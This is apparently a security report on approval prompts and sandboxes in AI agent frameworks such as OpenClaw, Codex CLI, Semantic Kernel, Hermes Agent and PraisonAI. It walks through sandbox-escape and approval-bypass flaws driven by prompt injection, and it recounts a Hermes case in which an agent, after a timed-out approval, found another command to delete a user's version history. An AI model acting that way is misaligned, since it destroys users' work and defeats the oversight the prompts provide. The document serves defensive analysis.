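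Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network because each limit depends on the other. An agent misled by prompt injection could send private files to an attacker if there were no network limit, and without a file limit it could easily escape the sandbox and then gain network access.

An agent running in a virtual machine can still reach any folders shared with it. A University of Cambridge guide covers Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines with their own kernels. It advises users to share extra folders only when the agent needs them, since each one adds to what the agent can read or change.

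InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits on files, the network and execution over relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The company changed its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along network routes that it had deliberately allowed.

### OpenClaw's unchecked container settings

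OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that a new installation runs commands on the gateway's computer without approval prompts, because the default assumes one trusted operator. Operators can turn sandboxing on for every session or for all but their main chat. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says this is "not a perfect security boundary" but limits the damage when the model does something foolish.

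The container advisories therefore mostly concern people who had chosen extra protection. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* placed 39 advisories at the container boundary and rated two critical and 14 high. Together those are 41% of the container advisories, slightly below the 45% rated high or critical for the gateway. Container flaws weren't unusually severe for OpenClaw, but they removed the protection meant to limit the damage from other flaws.

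The best-documented case is CVE-2026-27002. When OpenClaw started a container, it converted the operator's settings into instructions for Docker and passed them on without checking them. The instructions determined which host folders the container could access, which network it joined and which kernel restrictions applied.

The developers had assumed that the settings came from a trusted operator. *A Security Analysis* identifies three other possible sources: a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file, and an agent session that could write to the configuration. In the last case, the agent might help define the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. According to OSV, an operator could also paste in settings from an untrusted source.

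Unsafe settings could expose the host's system folders, connect the container to the host's network or turn off kernel restrictions. The worst setting gave the container access to the channel programs use to control Docker. A program in the container can then take over the host by having Docker start a second container with far wider access. OpenClaw's own test data included such a setting, and the code accepted it.

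The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.15. The main code change added 691 lines and removed six, and 208 of the new lines are a module that checks container settings. OpenClaw now refuses to share certain system folders, or any parent folder that would expose them. It also rejects settings that connect a container to the host's network or disable the kernel restrictions, and its security audit warns operators about dangerous settings.

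Containers also have to block unauthorized access from outside. *A Security Analysis* describes how OpenClaw's sandbox could be viewed through a remote desktop that required no login, so anyone who could reach the desktop over the network could control what was inside the sandbox. OpenClaw now protects the remote desktop with a password by default.

### Defaults and enforced limits

A default applies until somebody changes it. An enforced limit applies even when somebody asks for something else.

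OpenClaw's containers have no network access by default. Before the repair, a single setting could connect one to the host's network. OpenClaw had no rule against dangerous changes to the default, and Docker would apply the setting because it was valid. After the repair, OpenClaw rejects the setting before it reaches Docker.

*A Security Analysis* concludes from the size of the fix that OpenClaw's isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults. Line counts are a rough measure, since a code change can include tests and comments, but the maintainers removed only six lines, which suggests they had hardly any existing check to replace.

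Operators can also weaken a sandbox's defaults during ordinary work, without an attacker. OpenClaw's documentation warns that installing software in a container fails under the default settings, because installation needs a network connection, a writable system and an administrator account. To let the agent install a package, an operator has to loosen all three restrictions. The operator can allow a separate container network for the download, but OpenClaw still enforces a limit by refusing access to the host's own network.

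The February fix mainly blocked a list of settings, and the list was incomplete. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a sandbox network isolation bypass* (2026) records that version 2026.2.23 blocked sandboxes from using the host's network but let them join another container's network and reach the services there. OpenClaw now blocks this too, unless the operator turns on an override with "dangerously" in its name.

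The maintainers could probably have avoided the second advisory by enforcing the advice they gave in the first, which was to use either no network or Docker's standard separate network. If OpenClaw had accepted only those two options, it would have rejected the other container's network even if nobody had anticipated that setting. The list would have needed a few additions, because OpenClaw's sandboxed browser uses its own network, but omitting one would have caused an error message rather than a security hole.

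The rules for folders have grown in a similar way. The original list of forbidden folders covered system folders, and the current one also includes common places in a user's home folder where programs keep passwords and access keys. OpenClaw also checks each folder against a list of permitted locations. It resolves links before checking, so a harmless-looking name can't lead somewhere forbidden. Operators can override the list of permitted locations, but not the list of forbidden ones.

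These protections apply to Docker. OpenClaw can also run sandboxed commands on a remote machine over SSH, a standard way of logging in to other computers. The Docker settings have no effect there, and network access depends on the remote machine's own configuration. An operator who switches from Docker to SSH may therefore lose the network restriction without changing any network setting.

### Commands that ran outside the sandbox

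A container can be perfectly configured and still fail to protect anything, if the framework runs the action somewhere else.

One OpenClaw flaw let a sandboxed session start a child agent under a different configuration, including one with sandboxing turned off, in which case the child ran without a container. According to the title of GitLab's *OpenClaw's sandboxed sessions_spawn now enforces sandbox inheritance for cross-agent spawns* (2026), the maintainers made child agents inherit the sandbox.

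Another flaw let a sandboxed agent choose where an individual command ran, according to OSV's *Sandbox Escape via host Parameter Override in Exec Routing* (2026). OpenClaw accepted the location specified in the agent's tool call, so the command could run on another connected computer instead of in the container. The flaw affected versions from 2026.4.5 up to the fix in 2026.4.10, so new code apparently introduced it weeks after the maintainers had strengthened the container settings.

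OpenClaw now rejects such requests while a sandbox is active. If an operator explicitly requires a sandbox and none is available, the command fails instead of running on the host. Failing closed in this way matters because operators can easily overlook a missing sandbox when every command still works.

OpenClaw also has an automatic setting that uses a sandbox if one is available and otherwise runs the command on the gateway's computer. Separate settings control whether commands on that computer need approval, so an operator who turned prompts off because of the sandbox could end up with neither a sandbox nor approval prompts. OpenClaw provides a diagnostic command that shows which restrictions actually apply to a session.

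### Codex and the wrong folder

OpenAI's Codex CLI, the terminal version of its coding agent, had a sandbox flaw in 2025 that didn't involve containers. NVD lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-59532*, with affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 and a severity of 8.6.

Codex is supposed to let commands change files only in the folder where the user started the session. But the model also chose a working folder for each tool call, and Codex could allow changes there instead. OSV's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025) explains that this folder could be outside the user's project.

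Suppose someone starts Codex in a folder containing a website's code. If the model generates a command to run in the folder where that person keeps tax records, the sandbox could move its boundary to include that folder. Even if the sandbox correctly blocked changes outside the new boundary, it would not protect the tax records.

This probably affected approval too. Codex normally asks before editing files outside the project folder, so if it misidentifies that folder, it can apply this rule to the wrong files.

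The flaw did not affect the restriction on network access, which would have made it harder to send stolen files to an attacker. But Anthropic's warning about missing file limits also applies here, because an agent that can change files anywhere may be able to alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

In version 0.39.0, OpenAI changed Codex to set the sandbox boundary based on where the user started the session. The model can still propose a working folder, but that no longer determines the boundary. The Codex extension for code editors needed a separate update, to version 0.4.12, so extension users who updated only the terminal program would have remained exposed.

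### Semantic Kernel and a misplaced label

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. One of its plugins runs Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, with its own file system, so that the code can't access the computer running the agent. The plugin also includes functions for moving files in and out of the sandbox, and these run on the agent's computer.

Microsoft (2026) explains that developers had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool for the model. The label let the model set every argument, including where on the agent's computer to save the file, and the function didn't check that location. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create a harmful file inside the sandbox and then save it somewhere the computer would later run it.

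The cloud sandbox worked as designed, but Microsoft had built a route around it for developers and exposed that route to the model by mistake. A related flaw in the upload function could allow private files to be copied the other way, from the agent's computer into the sandbox.

The most important repair removed the label, so the model can no longer call the download function. For developers who call the function from their own code, Microsoft also added a check that resolves the full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Microsoft describes the equivalent protection for uploads as opt-in. Developers have to turn it on, so it depends on configuration, much as OpenClaw's containers did.

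GCVE's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) rates the flaw critical and gives 1.71.0 as the fixed version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. For developers who couldn't upgrade, it recommends a filter that checks each call to the two functions and accepts only listed locations.

The record is less clear about which package needs the update. The package is Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core in the record's description, but Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core in its machine-readable list and in NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026). Automatic scanners usually rely on the machine-readable list, so developers who use the plugin package should check its version themselves.

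Different limits failed in OpenClaw, Codex and Semantic Kernel, but each sandbox depended on information from the agent or model it was supposed to contain. OpenClaw accepted container settings that an agent might have influenced, Codex used the model's working folder to set the sandbox boundary, and Semantic Kernel let the model choose where files would be saved. Microsoft advises treating any tool argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. The same should apply to any setting that an agent can change.

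This similarity is hard to see from the weakness labels in the records. The OpenClaw container flaw is labeled as running with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), the Codex flaw as improper input validation (CWE-20) and the Semantic Kernel flaw as a failure to restrict file paths (CWE-22). Someone searching advisories for one of these labels would miss the other two flaws.

### Flaws in the engine and flaws around it

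None of these three flaws was in the engine, the underlying software that isolates a container or virtual machine. A newer version of Docker would still have shared whatever folder OpenClaw configured it to share. Engines also have flaws, but those need different fixes.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products for running AI-generated code. It counts the vulnerabilities published for the products' engines over the 24 months to 20 May 2026 and checks how far each product lagged behind its engine's releases. "Escapes" in the table includes flaws that could contribute to an escape, even if nobody has demonstrated a complete attack.

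| Product | Engine | Type | Engine CVEs | Escapes | State of the product's engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Virtual machine | 2 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker | Virtual machine | 2 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun | Virtual machine | 0 | 0 | Current |
| gVisor | gVisor | Kernel substitute | 3 | 0 | Current |
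| Daytona, default installation | runc | Container | 4 | 4 | Current |

gVisor sits between a container and a virtual machine. It handles most of a program's requests itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel.

The five engines had 11 published vulnerabilities in two years, while OpenClaw had 39 container advisories in two and a half months. Advisory counts are only loosely comparable, and many of OpenClaw's advisories were less serious than an escape. But the counts suggest that operators choosing an agent framework should worry at least as much about how the framework uses its engine as about the engine itself.

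A low count isn't proof of safety either. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refused to rank libkrun on its count of zero because they found no sign that its developers test it with fuzzing, which feeds software large amounts of unusual input to expose bugs. The engine counts also leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 CVEs in the same period. A container shares the host's kernel, so any of those flaws that an ordinary program can trigger may matter, whereas a virtual machine puts a second kernel between the program and the host.

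Daytona kept operators from using protections that its underlying engine, runc, supports. The researchers looked at seven extra protections that operators can add to a sandbox, such as filters on system functions and limits on the number of running programs. Runc supports all seven. But while OpenClaw had accepted unsafe settings when somebody supplied them, Daytona always started its containers in a privileged mode that turned several protections off, and it had no setting to change the mode. Operators could not add five of the seven protections without changing Daytona's source code.

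Fixes for runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always came out on the same day as the advisory. This shows good coordination more than speed, since the developers may have known about a flaw for months before publishing anything. gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the corresponding CVEs became public, so users who updated regularly were protected long before they could have read about the problem.

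Products sometimes took far longer to adopt those fixes. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, while the engine's developers had published 12 newer releases. Two of these fixed serious flaws, including one that could let a program escape the virtual machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute the delay to Arrakis having no policy for updating its engine. Daytona had the weakest type of isolation in the comparison but was up to date because its standard installation uses a current version of Docker.

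An operator therefore has to check the engine's version as well as the framework's. Anyone self-hosting E2B who checked would have found that the default version of Firecracker lacked a fix that had been available for at least 44 days. Customers of E2B's cloud service could not check, because the version it runs isn't public.

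## Hermes Agent and what counts as a vulnerability

Hermes Agent is an open-source personal agent from the AI company Nous Research. Nous Research's *The agent that grows with you* describes a program that stays on a user's machine or server, answers through messaging apps and builds its own skills. The agent stops asking for approval when its commands run in a container. Researchers have reported ways around its approval prompts as vulnerabilities, but the project's security policy no longer classifies them that way.

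### When Hermes asks for approval

According to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes prompts the user only when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. OpenClaw's allowlist mode, by contrast, prompts the user about any command that nobody has approved. When prompted by Hermes, the user can allow the command once, for the session or permanently, or deny it. If nobody answers within five minutes, Hermes denies the command.

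Many matches never reach a person because, in the default "smart" mode, a second language model reviews the command first. It approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and passes only uncertain cases to the user. This default is fairly new. In an April copy of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026), prompting the user was still the default.

Whether Hermes runs these checks at all depends on the backend, the component that executes its commands.

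| Backend | Where commands run | Does Hermes check for dangerous commands? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (default) | The operator's own machine, with no isolation | Yes | Command check and approval |
| SSH | A separate machine | Yes | Command check and approval, plus the separation between machines |
| Docker | A container | No | The container |
| Singularity (plugin) | A container, mainly for research computing | No | The container |
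| Modal, Daytona | A cloud sandbox | No | The cloud sandbox |
| Sprites (plugin), Vercel Sandbox | A small virtual machine in the cloud | No | The virtual machine |

The documentation says Hermes skips the checks because "the container itself is the security boundary". It recommends a container or cloud sandbox for production use, partly because this removes the need for approvals.

Operators can also write rules that block particular commands, and these still apply inside containers. But the list is empty by default, and a blocked command produces an error instead of a request for approval.

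### When a container can replace a prompt

Suppose someone asks Hermes to test unfamiliar code in a new Docker container. The container holds a copy of the code and nothing else of value, such as passwords. The worst command the agent could run would destroy the copy or waste some computing time. Asking a person to approve commands would add little except approval fatigue.

Suppose the operator also gives the container an access token for the company's code repository. A command in the container still can't delete files on the host, but it can use the token to overwrite the company's code on a remote server, because the repository accepts the token wherever the command runs. Hermes doesn't show an approval prompt in this case, though one might have caught the mistake.

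Hermes starts from fairly strict settings. Its Docker containers receive no environment variables from the host by default, and Hermes removes most of their administrative privileges. Several ordinary features then give the container more to lose:

- When a skill declares that it needs certain environment variables, Hermes forwards them to Docker and Modal automatically. An operator can therefore give a container credentials just by loading a skill.
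- Some skills also need credential files, such as the tokens for a Google account. Hermes mounts these as read-only in Docker, which stops the agent from changing them but not from reading or sending them.
- In persistent mode, the container's working folder survives between sessions. A destructive command can then erase weeks of work without touching anything else on the host.

The standard Docker security settings that Nous Research lists don't restrict network access, and the company warns that code in the container can read forwarded credentials and send them elsewhere.

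Aurpay's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that an independent audit in April rated the skipped prompts in version 0.8.0 critical for these reasons. Aurpay uses the article to promote its payment service, but the article's description of the skipped checks matches the official documentation. The rating seems about right for a container that holds production credentials but too high for an empty one.

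Containers themselves can also fail. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* describes a Linux kernel flaw that gives attackers full control of affected systems and may be reachable from some containers.

A more basic problem is that the container backends cover only part of Hermes. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (July 2026 copy) explains that they confine shell commands and file tools. Model Context Protocol servers and scripts run by the Python tool still start on the host, and plugins load into Hermes itself. For an agent that reads web pages or incoming email, the policy recommends sandboxing the whole program.

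### From "core security boundary" to heuristic

The April policy called the approval system "a core security boundary". It did not count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack got past the approval system, the tool restrictions or the container. A researcher who used a malicious web page to get a dangerous command past the approval prompt would have had a valid report.

The maintainers had reversed this by 31 May, when Open Agent AI Security (2026) quoted the new wording. The July copy reads, "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." It describes the approval gate as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often works but guarantees nothing. Ways around the gate are now out of scope, so they don't receive advisories. The maintainers still welcome them as ordinary bug reports or code contributions.

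The technical argument for this change is strong. A shell is a full programming language, so there are endless ways to write the same harmful action, and no list of dangerous patterns can include them all. OpenClaw spent months repairing its command checker, which supports this argument.

The documentation is still partly out of date. In November, the security page's introduction still described the page as covering "every security boundary", starting with command approval. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* describes the command checks more carefully, as a guardrail against an "honest-but-wrong agent", one that makes mistakes but isn't under an attacker's control.

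According to a commit message on GitCode, which hosts a copy of the Hermes project, the prompts failed to stop that kind of agent on 13 May. A user walked away while Hermes was waiting for permission to delete the folder that held a project's version history. The prompt timed out, and the agent deleted the folder anyway. A second user reported something similar.

The approval code correctly blocked the command, then sent the model a message saying that the command had timed out and shouldn't be retried. Some models responded by looking for a different command with the same effect. The maintainers issued a fix to establish that silence is not consent, and Hermes now tells the agent not to retry on its own after a timeout.

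No attacker was involved and the approval code had no flaw, so it would be hard to call this a vulnerability under either policy. But the user lost the folder to the kind of mistake the prompts are supposed to prevent.

### Reports marked as unanswered

By mid-November, stack.watch's *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent* listed 41 CVEs for Hermes in 2026. The descriptions of 28 of them end with the same sentence, which states that the vendor was contacted early but "did not respond in any way". Three of these 28 records also link to changes in Hermes's own code, so the sentence can't be a complete account of how the project handles security reports, even though it suggests that the project ignores them.

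The clearest case is CVE-2026-9353, published on 24 May. It concerns how Skills Guard, a scanner that checks add-on skills for signs of prompt injection, matched phrases of several words. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) links to a pull request (a proposed code change). Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.15.0 (2026.5.28)* (2026) lists the same pull request as an improvement to the scanner's multi-word patterns and credits the account that published the vulnerability write-up.

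The person who reported the flaw apparently also wrote the fix. The maintainers accepted it and released it four days after the CVE appeared, though they may never have answered the original message. After an update on 30 June, GitLab's entry still included the statement that the maintainers had not responded.

GitLab rates this flaw 7.3 out of 10, which is high. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) uses a newer version of the scoring system and rates it medium. Under the later Hermes policy, it isn't a vulnerability, because the policy treats Skills Guard as an aid to human review. The policy prescribes accepting the fix as an ordinary code contribution.

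CVE-2026-9368 is harder to dismiss by the project's own standards. Corgea's *hermes-agent has a sandbox issue* attributes the flaw to how the Python script tool handles environment variables. Nous Research's *Code Execution* lists the removal of keys and passwords from the tool's environment as one of its "security-critical invariants", and under the July policy the project accepts reports of credentials leaking because this removal failed. Corgea and GitLab's *CVE-2026-9368* (2026) both link to a commit in the Hermes repository. The link suggests the maintainers changed something relevant, but doesn't establish what they changed or whether they agreed with the report.

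The same uncertainty applies to CVE-2026-10222, a flaw in a function that cleans up environment settings. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10222* (2026) describes it as difficult to exploit, rates it 5.6 and lists 0.18.0 as the fixed version. The release notes in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.7.1* (2026) show that this version came out on 1 July, a month after the CVE. GitLab last updated its entry on 28 July. Most likely, somebody wrote the description before there was a fix, and databases later added the commit and version number without revising the text.

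None of the three records includes a reply from the maintainers or an objection to the report. The maintainers did respond to reports of other flaws. The record for CVE-2026-14617, a low-severity flaw in a filter that hides the model's reasoning from chat messages, quotes the project as calling the analysis and the proposed fix "both sound". The maintainers still declined to add a dedicated fix because they didn't think it justified the extra maintenance. The release notes for version 0.15.0 also cite two GHSA identifiers, which suggests the project was handling some reports through GitHub's advisory system in May.

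Two more of the records marked as unanswered concern the approval code. CVE-2026-9367 is about the function that detects dangerous commands, and CVE-2026-9350 is about missing authorization when Hermes runs tasks in batches. Both appeared on 24 May with a score of 7.3. The April policy treated a way past the approval system as a failure of a core boundary, but under the later policy a dangerous command that the detector fails to recognise doesn't count as a vulnerability. Since the policy changed between 18 April and 31 May, the reporter and the maintainers could each have been following a published version of it.

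### Where other projects draw the line

Hermes and OpenClaw make nearly the same assumption, that each agent has one trusted operator and that everyone on its list of permitted users is equally trusted. But OpenClaw's maintainers publish advisories for flaws that let an approval prompt be bypassed, while Hermes's policy doesn't count such flaws as vulnerabilities. The same mistake could therefore raise OpenClaw's advisory count but not Hermes's.

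Hermes does treat the identity of the approver as a security matter. Under the July policy, it is a vulnerability if someone outside the permitted list can answer an approval prompt, or if a messaging adapter accepts answers before the operator has set up a list. PraisonAI's Discord flaw, which let anyone in the channel say "yes", would have qualified. Hermes 0.15.0 fixed a problem of this kind for Feishu, where approval buttons now check who pressed them and in which chat.

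LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to collections of documents, excludes prompt injection from its security policy. Security researcher Christopher Lusk describes this exclusion in *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* and tests the kind of attack it covers. He placed one document containing hidden instructions among harmless ones and measured how often it changed the agent's choice of tool. Explicit instructions misdirected the agent 50% to 83% of the time when it received the raw text of the documents, but the hidden instructions had no measurable effect when LlamaIndex summarised the documents first.

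Lusk didn't report this as a vulnerability and considered LlamaIndex's policy reasonable. Still, a developer choosing between those two ways of retrieving documents would want to know the result, and under that policy it wouldn't appear in any advisory.

Lusk filed 18 advisories across the nine frameworks. Maintainers accepted and patched six and closed two as intended behaviour or disputed, while seven were still in the disclosure process. The article doesn't account for the other three. These figures are too small and incomplete to give a rejection rate. The article's date, April 2025, must be a mistake, because it covers OpenClaw, which didn't exist until that November.

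LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a series of connected steps, closed one of Lusk's reports as "by design". Lusk disagreed at first but later accepted that a security gap isn't always a vulnerability if the project has documented the behaviour.

### The case for a narrow scope, and its cost

If Hermes published an advisory for every dangerous command its patterns missed, the list would never end. Each fix would also give operators the impression that the prompt could now stop an attacker, when a reworded command might still get through. OpenClaw's maintainers rejected more reports than they published, even with a broader scope. A narrow scope leaves more time for flaws that expose credentials or give strangers access, and it makes clear to operators that they need a sandbox.

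But the default backend has no sandbox. On a standard installation, the command checks are the main protection for the user's files if the model is misled. Hermes also always refuses a short list of catastrophic commands. Under the July policy, anyone who uses this default while the agent reads untrusted content is outside the "supported security posture". Reading messages and web pages is much of what people want a personal agent for, so a large share of users may be outside that posture without knowing it.

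Those users also get no warning from GitHub, because its alerts don't cover ordinary improvements. To find out whether a release had strengthened the approval prompt, they would have to look through the release notes, and version 0.15.0 alone included 747 merged pull requests.

The exclusion is easiest to defend for dangerous commands that the patterns miss, and much harder to defend if Hermes flags a command, the user refuses it and Hermes runs it anyway. Preventing that doesn't require patterns that cover every possible shell command. The policy is unclear about such a case. It excludes ways around the approval gate, but it accepts reports of code that contradicts the documentation or an operator's reasonable expectations, and an operator who clicks "deny" can reasonably expect the command not to run.

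## Failure patterns across the cases

Approval can fail because a dangerous command never triggers a prompt or because a refused command runs anyway. These failures come from different mistakes and need different fixes. The advisories for OpenClaw and PraisonAI describe many of the same mistakes, even though the projects are separate and written mostly in different languages.

### The first step that broke

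An advisory belongs to the pattern that describes the framework's first mistake in the six steps of an approval. If two patterns fit at that step, the advisory belongs to the one whose usual repair would have stopped the reported failure.

Mistakes at later steps don't affect the result. If an approval screen hides half of a command, the person's approval means very little, even though the code that received it may have worked perfectly.

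| Pattern | First step broken | Example | Broken invariant | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check misread the action | 2 | OpenClaw looked for forbidden options by their exact spelling, but the program accepted other spellings (GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78) | The check interprets a command as the computer will | Refuse unclear commands, or run the result of the analysis instead of the original text |
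| The person saw or approved something other than what ran | 3, or 6 if the action changed later | OpenClaw's approval screen showed only the start of a long command (CVE-2026-53829) | The approved action is the one that runs | Show the whole action as plain text, store it and run only the stored version |
| Consent was reused too broadly | 5 | PraisonAI treated a "yes" to one shell command as a "yes" to all of them (CVE-2026-56074) | An answer covers only what the prompt described | Tie the approval to the arguments as well as the tool |
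| The gate was overridden or came too late | 2 if overridden, 3 if late | PraisonAI's web interface replaced the "manual" setting with automatic approval (CVE-2026-56075) | No action that needs approval runs without it | Remove the override, and have the component that runs the tool enforce the answer |
| The approver or the policy was not authenticated | 4 for approvers, 2 for policy | Any program that could connect to PraisonAI's gateway could add tools to the allowlist (CVE-2026-40149) | Only authorised people can approve actions or change the rules | Require a login for changes, and check approvers by permanent identifier |
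| A sibling path lacked the check | Usually 2 | PraisonAI's recipes loaded local tool files without the operator's consent after other paths had started to require it (CVE-2026-44334) | The same rule holds on every path | Send every path through one shared check |
| Containment was left to configuration | 6 | OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them (CVE-2026-27002) | No setting can widen the sandbox past a fixed limit | Reject unsafe settings, and refuse to run if the sandbox is missing |

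In most of these examples, no prompt appears for the harmful action, so telling users to read prompts more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Misread commands are also a problem in agents other than OpenClaw. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey in which text-matching guards were inadequate in all but one of the agents examined.

*ASTELD* groups four OpenClaw vulnerabilities under "approval system bypass", because in each one the approval code and the execution code worked from different versions of the same action. Coding by the first broken step splits the four into three patterns:

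- In CVE-2026-28460 and CVE-2026-34426, the check misread the action. One involved text that the shell joined together, and the other involved environment variables.
- In CVE-2026-29607, an "allow always" answer covered a wrapper instead of the program inside it, so OpenClaw reused consent too broadly.
- In CVE-2026-32065, the prompt displayed a command differently from how OpenClaw later interpreted it, so the person approved something other than what ran.

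*ASTELD* describes the common cause well, but correcting only what the approval prompt displays would have fixed just CVE-2026-32065.

A sibling path that lacks a check can also look like a check that misreads its input. GitLab's *GHSA-7qw2-w5rc-37x2* (2026) explains how PraisonAI recipes could approve their own dangerous tools. PraisonAI's policy checked the tools listed in one of the recipe's files, but PraisonAI took tools and approvals from another file when it ran the recipe. The flaw counts as a sibling path that lacked the check, because the check read its own file correctly and would have stopped the failure if it had also been applied to the other file.

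PraisonAI's Discord flaw fits the unauthenticated approver pattern better than the pattern of a missing check on a sibling path. The Slack and Telegram integrations did tie each answer to a request, but copying their check to Discord would not have established who was answering.

A few cases don't fit these patterns neatly. OpenClaw's name-matching flaws came before step 1, because they affected who could instruct the agent. They are closest to the unauthenticated approver, and checking a permanent identifier fixes both. The Codex flaw was a containment failure, although the sandbox boundary depended on the model's choice of folder rather than an operator's settings. The deletion of the Hermes user's version history fits no pattern, because the approval code blocked the command and the agent then found another way to delete the folder.

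### An approval page that could answer itself

PraisonAI can ask for approval on a local web page that shows the tool and its arguments. According to GitLab's *GHSA-63v4-w882-g4x2* (2026), the page treated the arguments as HTML instead of plain text, so a malicious argument could contain a script. When someone opened the page to review the request, the script could run in their browser and approve the request.

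This flaw began at step 3, when the page displayed untrusted text unsafely. Under the coding rule, it goes with the cases in which the person saw or approved something other than what ran, alongside the control characters that could alter OpenClaw's prompts. Judged by its outcome, it could also reasonably go with the unauthenticated approvers as a step 4 failure, because PraisonAI recorded a "yes" that no person had given.

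The possible fixes support this choice. The malicious program would never run if the page displayed arguments as plain text, but it might still succeed if PraisonAI added only a login, because it would run in the browser of someone who had already logged in.

Classifying each case by its first failure loses information when an advisory describes two mistakes. In the PraisonAI service described in GitLab's entry for GHSA-4869-x4pr-q22x, anyone could submit a workflow without logging in, and the workflow could approve its own dangerous tools. The missing login comes first, so it determines the pattern. But if a maintainer added only a login, any logged-in user could still skip approval. Maintainers therefore need a list of everything that failed, even though a single label makes cases easier to compare.

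### What larger datasets add

These cases can't show how common each pattern is. Most come from OpenClaw and PraisonAI, and all have enough public detail to trace the mistake. If the table had more examples of reused consent than of late approval, that would reflect the choice of cases and wouldn't be reliable evidence about agent frameworks in general.

Adding every published advisory would not solve this, because totals also depend on how closely people have examined each project. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, an analysis by the security vendor Safety, counted 120 advisories for PraisonAI in the first half of 2026 and six for LangChain and its related packages, but warned against using such totals to measure risk.

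Larger datasets are still useful for seeing what kinds of flaws people report. Shifat and colleagues removed advisories for packages with little connection to language models from their dataset, then took a random sample of 100 from the rest. Two researchers labelled each sampled advisory with one or more risks from a list of ten published by OWASP, a non-profit that produces security guidance.

| Risk | What it covers | Advisories out of 100 |
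|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or other software that the application depends on | 44 |
| Excessive agency | A model with so much autonomy or permission that it can cause harm | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that makes a model behave in ways its developers didn't intend | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Exposure of private or confidential data | 17 |
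| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts computing resources or money | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Software that uses a model's output without checking it | 12 |

The categories overlap, since 37 advisories had more than one label. Agreement between the two researchers was fairly high for a task that requires so much judgement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

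The 20% figure for excessive agency isn't an estimate of approval failures, though excessive agency sounds like the closest match. An agent can have excessive agency because its developers never included an approval step, and an approval gate can also fail in an agent with modest permissions.

Seven advisories involved prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency together. Typically, untrusted text influences the model, the software accepts the model's output without proper checks, and a powerful tool acts on that output. Approval prompts are one way to interrupt this sequence before the tool acts.

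Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) was the most common label in the 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied, appearing in 77. Path traversal, in which software reaches files outside the intended folder, appeared in 31, command injection in 30, and a general access-control label in 21. Six labels for missing or faulty authentication, authorization and access control covered 146 advisories, about a third of the total.

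The rest varied widely, with 84 types of weakness in all. The sample leaves out 156 of the 602 advisories OpenClaw had published by mid-May, mostly because the researchers couldn't find the code change that fixed the flaw.

Command injection (CWE-78) and path traversal each account for about 6% or 7% of the advisories in both datasets. The big difference is incorrect authorization, which accounts for 17% of the OpenClaw advisories. It isn't among the ten most frequent labels in Shifat and colleagues' data, so it can have occurred at most 11 times in their 295 advisories, or under 4%.

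The type of software probably explains much of this. Shifat and colleagues included data-processing libraries and programs that run models. Many of these make few decisions about permission, while OpenClaw constantly has to decide who may do what. The datasets also barely overlap in time, because one ends in January 2026 and the other begins on the last day of that month.

### How the labels hide a defeated approval

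A CWE label describes a mistake in code, but not whether the code was supposed to enforce a person's decision. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50805* (2026) lists PraisonAI's reuse of shell approvals simply as "Incorrect Authorization" (CWE-863). The label is accurate because PraisonAI permitted something it should have blocked, but a search for CWE-863 would also find flaws that involve no approval prompt, such as an online shop letting one customer open another's invoice.

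The same search would also miss many approval failures. The advisory about PraisonAI's approval page is titled as cross-site scripting (XSS), a familiar web flaw with its own label. A file that changes after someone approves it would naturally be labeled CWE-367, which covers errors that arise between checking something and using it. Zhang and colleagues found ten OpenClaw advisories with that label, but it doesn't show whether the check involved a person.

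CWE labels can be unreliable. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues planned to sort 221 vulnerabilities in 50 agent applications by their existing labels, but found that some labels overlapped, some were missing and some were wrong. One code injection flaw, for example, was labeled as missing authorization. The researchers instead reclassified every vulnerability into 14 broader types.

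The study also recorded root causes, and only one of the 221 vulnerabilities came from displaying misleading information. This is weak evidence that misleading approval prompts are rare, because the study mainly considered applications running on servers, where the attacker's aim was to take over the server. Any of these applications that had no approval prompt couldn't have had a misleading one.

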